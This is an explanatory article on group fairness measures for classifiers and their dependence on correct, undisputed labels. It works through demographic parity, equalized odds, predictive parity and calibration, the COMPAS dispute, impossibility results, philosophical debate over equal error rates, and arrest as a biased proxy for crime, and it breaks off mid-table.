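# Group fairness measures for classifiers and their dependence on correct, agreed labels

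## Predictions, groups and labels: what a fairness measure is computed from

Group fairness measures are statistics that compare how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, treats different groups of people. Lenders use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, and some courts in the United States use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again while awaiting trial. To check whether such a system treats Black and white people alike, an auditor usually counts how often it makes errors about each group. The auditor identifies errors by comparing each prediction with a label, which is the answer recorded in the dataset as correct for that person. Most of the measures assume that the labels are right and that nobody reasonably disputes them, though neither assumption appears in the formulas.

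### Scores, thresholds and the two-by-two table

A binary classifier gives one of two answers about each case. Suppose a lender wants to know which applicants would default. The classifier takes in an applicant's records, such as income and credit history, and most classifiers turn these into a score between 0 and 1 that can serve as an estimated chance of default. Someone then chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and the classifier flags every applicant who scores at or above it. Which answer counts as "positive" is a convention. Here positive means default, so a flag counts against the applicant, while in a hiring tool the positive answer is usually the job. A loan officer may weigh the flag against other things, but Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that research on fairness often reduces the decision to granting or denying the loan.

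An applicant who scores 0.6 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Raising the threshold can reduce the number of people flagged who would have repaid, but it can also miss more people who would not. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, a history of fairness definitions, point out that developers sometimes train a model to be fair at its default threshold, but that a different threshold can give a very different result. Error rates therefore describe a model at one particular threshold.

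Suppose the lender runs the classifier on the original applications of forty past borrowers, twenty in group A and twenty in group B. Their loans have ended, so the lender has a record of who defaulted.

| | Group A, defaulted | Group A, repaid | Group B, defaulted | Group B, repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 (true positives) | 3 (false positives) | 8 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) |
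| Not flagged | 1 (false negative) | 12 (true negatives) | 2 (false negatives) | 6 (true negatives) |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

The error rates are calculated down the columns. The true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the classifier catches, which is 80% in both groups (4 of 5 in group A and 8 of 10 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier flags, which is 20% in group A (3 of 15) and 40% in group B (4 of 10). An auditor could therefore report that the classifier wrongly flags good borrowers twice as often in group B. The positive predictive value, calculated along the top row, is the share of flagged people who defaulted. It is 57% in group A (4 of 7) and 67% in group B (8 of 12), so by this measure a flag is somewhat more reliable in group B. The base rate is the share of a group whose label is positive, and it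 does not depend on the classifier. It is 25% in group A and 50% in group B.

### What goes into a group measure

All of these comparisons use three columns: predictions, group membership and labels. In Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for fairness audits, these are `y_pred`, `sensitive_features` and `y_true`. The library splits the data by group, computes the same statistic for each, and reports the largest difference or the smallest ratio between groups.

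The documentation describes `y_true` as "the ground-truth labels". Scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix*, the standard Python function for building the two-by-two table, describes it as "Ground truth (correct) target values". The word "correct" is an instruction to the user about what to supply. The software needs columns of matching length, but it cannot compare the labels with anything outside the dataset.

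A ten-person example in the Fairlearn documentation shows how much a single label can affect a fairness measure. The classifier gives the positive answer to four of five women and two of five men. It agrees with the label for four of the women and three of the men, so its accuracy is 80% for women and 60% for men. If one man whom the classifier marked positive and the dataset marked negative turned out to have the wrong label, correcting it would raise the men's accuracy to 80% and close the gap without changing any prediction. In an audit of thousands of people, one wrong label would hardly matter, but many errors in the same direction within one group would. The shares of women and men who get the positive answer stay at 80% and 40% after the correction, because that statistic depends only on the predictions and group membership. Fairlearn nevertheless requires a label column to compute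 it, and the worked example in *Advanced Usage of MetricFrame* fills the column with the integers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Fairlearn can also put confidence intervals around its figures by bootstrapping, which means recomputing them on many random resamples of the data. Every resample reuses the same labels, so a narrow interval is evidence that the sample is large enough but not that the labels are right.

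Records of group membership can also be wrong. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, observe that ethnicity labels are subjective and that people may report them differently at different times and places. An error in recorded group membership puts a person in the wrong group's table, whereas an error in the target label puts them in the wrong column of their own group's table.

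### The fact, the record and the prediction

The lender wants to know whether this person would repay the loan if she got it. It records something narrower, perhaps "no payment more than 90 days late within 24 months". The value on file is the recorded label. The true label is the value the file would hold if it captured without error whether she would repay. The two-by-two table compares the prediction with the recorded label, whereas a complaint of unfair treatment concerns the true label.

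If a borrower pays on time but her bank credits the money to the wrong account, her recorded label is "defaulted" although her true label is "repaid". If the classifier then flags her, she appears in the table as a true positive. She is actually a false positive, but the false positive rate leaves her out because it is computed from the recorded labels.

Even careful writing can treat a recorded label as the fact it stands for. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* uses a model trained on synthetic hiring data, where the label is a column named "hired". The model's false negative rate, the share of positives it misses, is 19% for men, 26% for women and 36% for non-binary applicants. The chapter explains equal error rates as meaning that the classifier is no more likely to reject suitable candidates of one gender than of another. But the label records the employer's decisions,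 not the candidates' suitability. If the employer rejected suitable women, the false negative rate doesn't count it as an error when the model rejects the same women. This does no harm in the chapter, which uses made-up data only as an illustration, but the same problem would arise with real hiring records.

Buyl and De Bie give the example of predictive policing, where the dataset may record who was arrested when the fact of interest is who committed a crime. If the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, arrests are not comparable between groups. They conclude that without a ground truth one cannot even measure fairness for COMPAS, an American court risk tool whose false positive rates became the subject of a public dispute. That is a little too strong, because an auditor who knows roughly how often the records err, and in which direction, can still put limits on the true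 rates, though not calculate them directly from the records.

### Wrong, missing and disputed labels

Sometimes the label is wrong about a fact. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from lending, where some measures of past repayment cover only loans from formal banking institutions, while immigrant communities, at least historically, did more of their borrowing informally. Those measures then understate how well people in these communities have repaid. Someone could find the right answer, for instance by tracing the informal loans of a few hundred applicants and comparing the results with the file. Statisticians call this measurement error, or differential measurement error when it is greater for some groups than for others. Better measurement helps or, failing that, a decent estimate of how often the records are wrong in each group.

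An applicant whom the lender refused has no label, because she never had the chance to repay. This problem is usually called selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision. The forty borrowers in the example all got loans, so their error rates leave out everyone the lender refused. Better record-keeping can't recover the missing outcomes, because they never occurred. The lender can create some by approving applicants it would normally refuse, which costs money, or an analyst can make an assumption about them.

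One assumption Mitchell and colleagues discuss is that, among people with the same recorded information, those who were refused would have repaid as often as those who were approved. It can't be applied to a profile the lender has never approved, because there is nobody to compare with. The analyst can extrapolate from other profiles, but machine-learning models can perform poorly on kinds of people absent from their training data. The analyst can instead trust the earlier decisions, which in the pretrial case means assuming that every defendant of a type no judge ever released would have committed a crime if released. Mitchell and colleagues consider such assumptions convenient but unlikely to hold.

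Other labels remain in doubt even when everybody agrees about what happened. Suppose a borrower falls four months behind during an illness, renegotiates, and eventually pays back all she owes. A lender and a consumer advocate could disagree about whether she defaulted, even if the file is complete and accurate. Existing records already reflect choices of this kind. In the United States a bankruptcy drops off a person's credit report after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial tool that stops counting a missed court date against a defendant after a set period. Both rules reflect a view of how people ought to be judged, and neither makes the record more accurate. More data will not settle such a question. Asking more raters only shows how opinion divides, and taking the majority's answer treats the majority's view as the truth. Somebody has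 to choose a standard and defend the choice, or report the results under each one.

One dataset can have all of these faults. Re-arrest as a measure of reoffending misses the crimes that police never detect, and defendants who stay in jail have no outcome at all. Mitchell and colleagues add that even a perfect count of crimes would still reflect how a society defines crime. An auditor needs to tell these faults apart. One who mistakes a dispute for an error will bring in an expert to relabel the cases, and the choice of expert will then settle a question that was open. Treating a plain recording error as a matter of opinion is at least as bad, because the error goes uncorrected and continues to hurt the people it affects.

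### The biased "criterion" in employment and educational testing

Psychologists faced the same problem sixty years ago, when the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education and they had to ask whether their tests discriminated. They called what a test predicts the criterion, such as college grades for an admissions test or job performance for a hiring test. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, gave the first formal definition: a test is biased for members of a group if it consistently predicts criterion scores that are too high or too low for them. She compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges. She found no significant difference at two of them, but at the third the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get. By her definition the test was slightly biased in their favour,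 but that conclusion depends on the grades themselves being unbiased. Hutchinson and Mitchell remark that the SAT may be biased and college grades more so, in which case the test could overpredict Black students' grades and still understate their ability. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike complained that the whole discussion had assumed the criterion to be "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure".

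Courts and regulators also worried that measures of job performance could be biased. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its employment tests with a study of 105 employees, four of them Black, that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings. The mill had asked the supervisors little more than who "did a better job", a standard the Court called "extremely vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations". The Court also quoted a warning in federal guidelines that minority workers might get unfairly low criterion scores even from unprejudiced supervisors, for example because, as new employees, they had had less opportunity to learn the job. *An Investigation of Sources of Bias in the Prediction of Job Performance* (Campbell, Crooks and colleagues, 1973) reported on a six-year study of workers such as medical laboratory assistants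 and cartographic technicians. According to an account of the research, *Study Explodes Employment Test Myths*, supervisors' ratings appeared most lenient when rater and worker came from the same ethnic group. Under the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), still in force, employers should consider possible bias both in choosing a criterion and in applying it. Yet the same document defines unfairness by test-score differences that do not show up in "a measure of job performance", so a biased test would pass if the performance measure had the same bias.

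The formulas also date from those years. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, Robert Linn described but did not recommend equal positive predictive values the same year, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together in 1976. The work then nearly stopped. Researchers could not agree on which definition to prefer, and Cole wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could unequivocally show a test to be fair or unfair. Around 2016, with the COMPAS dispute in the news, machine-learning researchers adopted mathematically identical measures under the names equal opportunity, predictive parity and equalized odds.

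## The main measures and how each one uses the labels

Group fairness measures differ mainly in where the label enters the calculation. Some measures sort people by label and compare the predictions, others sort people by prediction and compare the labels, and one doesn't use the label. In the formulas, Y is the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), Ŷ is the prediction, S is the score and G is the group, either A or B. For example, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) is the share of people with a positive label who get a positive prediction.

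### Five definitions

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, means that the classifier flags the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Statistical parity ignores the label, so an auditor can compute it without any record of outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it.

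Equal opportunity means that the true positive rate is the same in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equal opportunity compares how often the classifier flags people with a positive label in each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the name for cases where the positive outcome is desirable. If "positive" means repaying a loan, the measure requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. If "positive" means default or rearrest, the people with a claim to be left alone are those with negative labels, so the matching requirement is an equal false positive rate.

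Equalized odds covers both:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to each be equal across groups. This means that once you know someone's label, knowing their group doesn't help you guess the classifier's prediction. Some authors call this measure separation or error rate balance. *Common fairness metrics*, the Fairlearn library's guide to these measures, says that equalized odds also assumes that the label is a good measurement of what it stands for, though the formula does not include this.

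Predictive parity puts the label on the other side of the bar:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value to be the same in each group. To calculate this value, the auditor takes the people the classifier flagged and finds the fraction who have a positive label. The measure therefore uses the label as the outcome to be predicted.

Equal calibration, or sufficiency, applies the same idea to every score s instead of only to the flag:

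P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version, in which the share must also match the score. In each group, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 must have a positive label.

Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity. Suppose a classifier flags everyone who scores 0.6 or more, the only scores in that range are 0.6 and 0.9, and both are calibrated in each group. If 80 of the 100 flagged people in group A scored 0.6 and 20 scored 0.9, 66 of them will have positive labels. If 20 of the 100 flagged people in group B scored 0.6 and 80 scored 0.9, 84 will. Calibration does guarantee predictive parity when the score has only two values. Predictive parity does not guarantee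 calibration even then, because it covers only the people the classifier flags, while calibration covers everyone. Equalized odds does not have this problem. Hardt and colleagues show that if people with the same label have the same distribution of scores in both groups, every threshold gives the groups equal error rates.

### A worked example with correct labels

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each and every label is correct. The classifier flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups. Group A has 500 positives. The table shows the results if group B also has 500 positives and if it has only 200.

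| | Group A, 500 positives | Group B, 500 positives | Group B, 200 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 400 | 640 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 50% | 32% |

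With 500 positives in each group, every measure is equal across the groups. If group B has 200 instead, equalized odds and equal opportunity still hold, but the other measures differ between the groups. Half of the flagged people in B are negatives, compared with a fifth in A, and the classifier flags 50% of A and 32% of B. Calibration also fails if we treat "flagged" and "not flagged" as two scores, because 20% of the unflagged people in A are positives, compared with 6% in B (40 of 680).

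The classifier makes errors at the same rates in both versions of group B, but the mix of people has changed. There are fewer positives to catch and more negatives to flag by mistake, so a flag is weaker evidence that a person is positive.

If group A's results stay fixed, adjusting the classifier for group B to match either group A's positive predictive value or its share of people flagged would make the two groups' error rates unequal. To reach a positive predictive value of 80% while still catching 160 positives, the classifier could flag only 40 of B's 800 negatives, a false positive rate of 5% instead of 20%. To flag 50% of group B, it would have to flag 500 people, of whom at most 200 are positives. At least 300 would be negatives, so the false positive rate would be at least 37.5%.

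Demographic parity and equalized odds generally conflict when groups have different base rates. If p is a group's base rate, the classifier flags a share p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR of the group, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Equalized odds requires these two rates to be the same in both groups, so the difference in the share flagged is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is useless because it flags negatives at the same rate as positives.

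Bargh and colleagues give an example of a useless classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. A bank preselects mortgage applicants from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repaid on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 did. In both groups, the classifier picks 30% of those who repaid and 30% of those who did not. It therefore selects 30% of each group despite base rates of 33% and 10%, and is no better than random selection at finding applicants who repay.

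### Why predictive parity and equal error rates conflict

The conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds follows from counting true and false positives. A group of N people with base rate p contains p × N positives and (1 − p) × N negatives. If FNR is the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate, the classifier produces p × (1 − FNR) × N true positives and (1 − p) × FPR × N false positives.

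Among flagged people, the share of true positives is PPV, the positive predictive value, and the share of false positives is 1 − PPV. The ratio of false to true positives is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV. Using the two counts for the same ratio gives

(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

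For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B, with 200 positives, it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. The two groups have the same false positive rate only because B's lower base rate and lower positive predictive value offset each other.

If both groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so that group must have the higher false positive rate. Better training cannot remove this conflict, because the equation holds for any set of predictions. The exception is a classifier whose flags are always right, because its PPV is 1, which makes the middle factor zero and the false positive rate zero in both groups.

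Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They require calibration in their stricter sense, equal average scores for positives in both groups, and equal average scores for negatives in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

To see why, let h be the average score of positives and k the average score of negatives, both the same across the two groups. The average score in a group with base rate p is then p × h + (1 − p) × k. Calibration makes that average equal to p, so p × (1 − h) = (1 − p) × k. If k is 0 and h is 1, the scores are perfect. Otherwise p/(1 − p) must equal k/(1 − h), and since h and k are the same in both groups, p must be too. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if scores nearly meet all three conditions, either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.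 The result also applies to scores that a judge or a loan officer assigns by hand.

Philosophers have since looked for a weaker condition than calibration that would avoid the conflict. One candidate, base rate tracking, requires only that the average scores of two groups differ by as much as their base rates do. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that even this condition conflicts with equalized odds outside trivial cases. By the algebra above, the average scores differ by the difference in base rates times (h − k), so tracking requires h − k to be 1, which again means perfect prediction. However, Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, describe a condition they call Spanning, which follows from calibration and keeps some of its properties but is compatible with equalized odds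 in non-trivial cases.

In all these proofs, a group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded label is positive. Uneven policing can therefore make the measures conflict in arrest data even when two groups reoffend equally often.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict concerns COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method note for a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, describes an audit of the tool in Broward County, Florida, where officials used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as a positive label, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests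 for missing a court hearing.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

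Northpointe replied that these were the wrong statistics. According to Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, they did not account for the two groups' different base rates and so led ProPublica to a false conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe argued for predictive parity instead, and Chouldechova confirms that COMPAS satisfied it, at least approximately, for any cutoff at or above the one ProPublica used. Even in ProPublica's table, a flag was about as reliable for one group as for the other. In a separate rejoinder, Anthony Flores and colleagues found that calibration also held.

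Both sides' calculations were broadly right, and Chouldechova's equation connects the two sets of figures. If white defendants had kept their base rate of 39% but had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The difference in base rates alone would therefore produce a gap of about 17 percentage points, compared with the 21-point gap ProPublica found.

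The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a rule under which flagged defendants get a harsher penalty, and shows that the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend equals the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend about six days longer there on average than white defendants with no new arrest. The gap remains when only scores of 8 or more count as a flag, so it does not depend on ProPublica's cutoff, which some critics thought too low. In the first version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) also found the gap within groups of defendants facing minor charges who had similar numbers of prior offences.

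An error in the COMPAS data affected the two kinds of measure differently. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling the dataset left too many reoffenders in it, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the positive predictive value, which depends on the mix of positives and negatives. It hardly affected the false positive rate, which uses only the negatives, or the false negative rate, which uses only the positives. The labels themselves could still be right, because the mistake was in which people the dataset included. A wrong label does more damage to error rates than this kind of mistake because it moves a person from the calculation of one rate to that of the other.

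ProPublica and Northpointe evaluated the tool against the same recorded label, a new arrest, but disagreed about whether to sort defendants by that label or by the tool's score.

### The perfect predictor, and what it is perfect at

Hardt and colleagues prefer equalized odds to demographic parity for reasons separate from the COMPAS debate. Demographic parity allows a lender to choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. When base rates differ, it also rules out a predictor that is always right, even though such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". Equalized odds always permits this predictor, because if Ŷ = Y for everyone, the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 0% in every group. More accurate predictors generally satisfy equalized odds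 more easily, so a developer who wants fairness also has a reason to want accuracy.

Hardt and colleagues tested these measures on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using a correction that leaves the trained model unchanged. For equal opportunity, the lender sets a separate threshold for each racial group so that the same share of people who would not default qualifies in every group. For equalized odds, it generally also has to decide some borderline cases at random. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults were hardest to predict, and so could no longer benefit from its better predictions for white applicants.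 Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it shifts the cost of poor prediction from the applicants to the lender, the only one of the two who can pay for better data.

The argument is persuasive if Y is the actual outcome. But in practice Y is whatever label the dataset records, and the same reasoning would justify using any set of labels, even wrong ones. Suppose an employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and 500 of each are suitable for the job. A manager marks all 500 suitable men as suitable but only 200 of the suitable women. A classifier that copies the manager's marks satisfies equalized odds when we score it against those marks, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% for both sexes. When we score it against the true labels, it finds all of the suitable men but only 40% of the suitable women.

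The classifier selects exactly the people with positive marks, so it also satisfies the other measures that use labels, including predictive parity and calibration. Any recorded label is therefore fair by definition under these measures, since a perfect copy of it always passes. The classifier fails demographic parity, because it selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women. But the difference would be the same if only 200 of the women had been suitable, so an auditor cannot tell from this measure whether the manager was wrong. *Common fairness metrics* nevertheless suggests demographic parity for data with known biases, on further assumptions about the world.

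Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the label. They warn in their conclusion that the measurement of the target "might in itself be unreliable or biased" and that choosing it takes expertise in the field concerned. In their own credit data, they counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. At a common cutoff for ordinary mortgages, about 18% of people default in that sense, but the chance of default on a particular new loan is about 2%. They chose the broader label because it made the contrast between their measures easier to see. A lender using the same scores to approve new loans would need the narrower label and would get different error rates.

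Hardt and colleagues also prove that correct labels would not be enough to identify discrimination. They construct one imaginary population in which the most accurate score uses group membership, or a stand-in for it such as the language people speak at home, and another in which it uses only income, which directly affects whether people repay. Only the first score looks like profiling, but the joint distribution of label, group and score is the same in both populations, so no test that uses only those three variables can tell the two cases apart. They therefore treat a violation of equalized odds as grounds for further investigation, not as proof of unfairness. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, takes a similar view of all such criteria and argues that much of the trouble with them comes from treating them as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness.

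### Long's objection to equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. Long grants that the labels are exact, so better records would not rebut the argument.

Long proposes that a fair procedure gives proper weight to each person's interest in avoiding a mistake, and that it should do this through its choice of decision threshold. Suppose wrongly detaining a defendant is four times as bad as wrongly releasing one, and correct decisions do no harm. The court then minimizes expected harm by detaining only people whose chance of reoffending is above 80%. If mistakes are equally bad for members of both groups, the court should use the same threshold for both.

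Calibration matters on this view because a miscalibrated score changes the threshold without anyone noticing. If a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, a court that detains everyone with an 8 takes a 20% risk of error with white defendants and a 40% risk with Black defendants. Long allows different thresholds where detention harms one group more, as it may harm Black defendants and their communities. The greater harm would justify the difference whatever the base rates were.

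In Long's main example, a teacher grades papers from two discussion sections, and each paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 in Section 2, of which 4 are mistakes. If a B counts as the positive answer, the false positive rate is 10% in Section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in Section 2 (4 of 10).

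Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that this mistake was four times as likely to happen to him as to a student in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about the difference between the sections. The teacher would have read the same paper the same way, and a B from this teacher has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. Filbert therefore has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. Long argues that if a gap in error rates gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, then nobody has a complaint about the gap, and so it is not unfair.

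Long adds that equalizing the rates would often lead to bad decisions. The teacher would have to grade Section 2 more generously or Section 1 more harshly, only because more papers in Section 2 deserved a B. If a city used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. In the actual dispute, equalizing the rates happens to favour the disadvantaged group, and Long thinks this explains much of its appeal.

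Long also attributes the appeal of equal false positive rates to a confusion with lotteries. If a court knew which defendants were harmless and still had to detain some of them, it should give each the same chance of escaping detention, which would make the false positive rates equal. But a court that knew this would not need a prediction. Long accepts that the rates can matter indirectly, because detaining a large share of a community's harmless members may do cumulative damage, and a gap in the rates can be a symptom of miscalibration.

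In the worked example with 200 positives in group B, the classifier satisfies equalized odds but fails Long's standard. A flagged person in B has a 50% chance of being a negative, compared with 20% in A, so a court that treated all flags alike would run a greater risk of error with flagged members of B. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions this standard too, arguing that in ordinary hiring we do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias.

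### A reply that depends on the true label

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) gives the best reply to Long. It uses the same classroom example but replaces the sections with religious groups and makes the numbers more extreme. A teacher grades papers from 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, giving 300 of the Buddhists a B and the other 3 an A, and 300 of the Muslims an A and the other 3 a B. Each grade has a two-thirds chance of being right in both groups. Yet these equally reliable grades don't give deserving students an equal chance of an A. Of the 201 Muslims whose papers deserve an A, 200 get one, compared with only 2 of the 102 Buddhists.

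Long holds fixed what the teacher could know, and among students given a B, the chance of a mistake is the same in each group. Loi and colleagues instead hold fixed what the student deserves. They argue that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same expected benefit from a procedure, regardless of socially important group membership. They accept that a procedure may involve luck, as long as the luck does not favour one such group. This answers the case of Filbert without denying Long's intuition about it, because discussion sections, unlike race and religion, have no wider social importance.

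The principle leads to equalized odds when the decision is itself the benefit or harm and the true label justifies it. Loi and colleagues give the example of a city that pays families to keep children in school, on the assumption that the money should go to exactly the children who would otherwise drop out. Those children should then have the same chance of getting the money, whatever their race. Calibration is the right standard in other cases, such as when a company decides which amateurs are safe enough to drive a racing car. There the benefit or harm comes from what happens on the track, and the company's decision justifies exposing people to it.

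Loi and colleagues admit that their answer in the school case has an awkward result. If more Black children than white children would drop out, equalized odds means that the white children who get the money are less likely to have needed it. They reply that every available standard has some counterintuitive consequence when base rates differ, and that theirs at least follows from a principle. They also argue that if courts convicted 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, most people would call it unfair even if race was not the cause. Long could answer that this intuition comes from the lottery case, since a court doesn't know who is innocent. Someone who thinks fairness depends only on what the decision-maker could have known will probably side with Long. But the reply does show that Long's conclusion depends on that view of fairness as well as on the arithmetic.

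The reply also makes equalized odds depend more on the label than the formula suggests. In the school example, Loi and colleagues require that the observations of who dropped out not be biased in favour of either group. If they were biased, children with the same recorded label would not be equal in the respect that justifies the payment, so there would be no reason to give them equal chances. COMPAS does not clearly meet this condition. If anything about the future can justify detaining a defendant, it is the crime the person would commit, and an arrest is only evidence of that. Long makes the same point against the defenders of COMPAS, arguing that because policing may be racially biased, scores calibrated for rearrest can be miscalibrated for reoffending.

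## How recorded labels depart from the facts they stand for

The COMPAS audits treated a new arrest as a new crime. Many labels are substitutes like this, chosen because nobody recorded the fact of interest. Others are a doctor's or an employer's opinion, exist for only some of the people, or come from a badly assembled dataset. The damage depends partly on how the errors are distributed. Errors are called even label noise if they occur at the same rate in every group, regardless of a person's other characteristics. They are called label bias if their rate or direction differs between groups, as it does in arrest records and medical bills.

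### Arrest as a proxy for offending

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for one that was not or could not be recorded, as a new arrest stands in for a new crime. Someone who commits a crime but avoids arrest is wrongly labeled negative, and someone arrested by mistake is wrongly labeled positive. Either error can be more common in one group, because an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the person did.

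For drug crime, arrest records probably overstate Black people's share of offending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for a drug offence. A drug sale has no victim to call the police, so arrests depend heavily on where officers look. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describe a Seattle study that estimated who was delivering drugs from surveys and direct observation. Because the police concentrated on certain areas, they arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate how often drivers were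 speeding, and found that ticketing rates still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for estimated speeding.

Uneven policing also changes how much crime an arrest record reflects. Suppose two defendants have three earlier arrests each, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that defendant has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a model using neighbourhood to predict arrests would still rate this defendant as the higher risk. That rating would be correct as a prediction of arrest, even though the other defendant would be more likely to commit a crime.

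Researchers have often considered arrests for violent crime much less biased. Victims' descriptions of offenders give roughly the same racial mix as arrest records, and police have less discretion about whether to arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this assumption with crime reports that police in 16 US states submitted to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how many led to an arrest.

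| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
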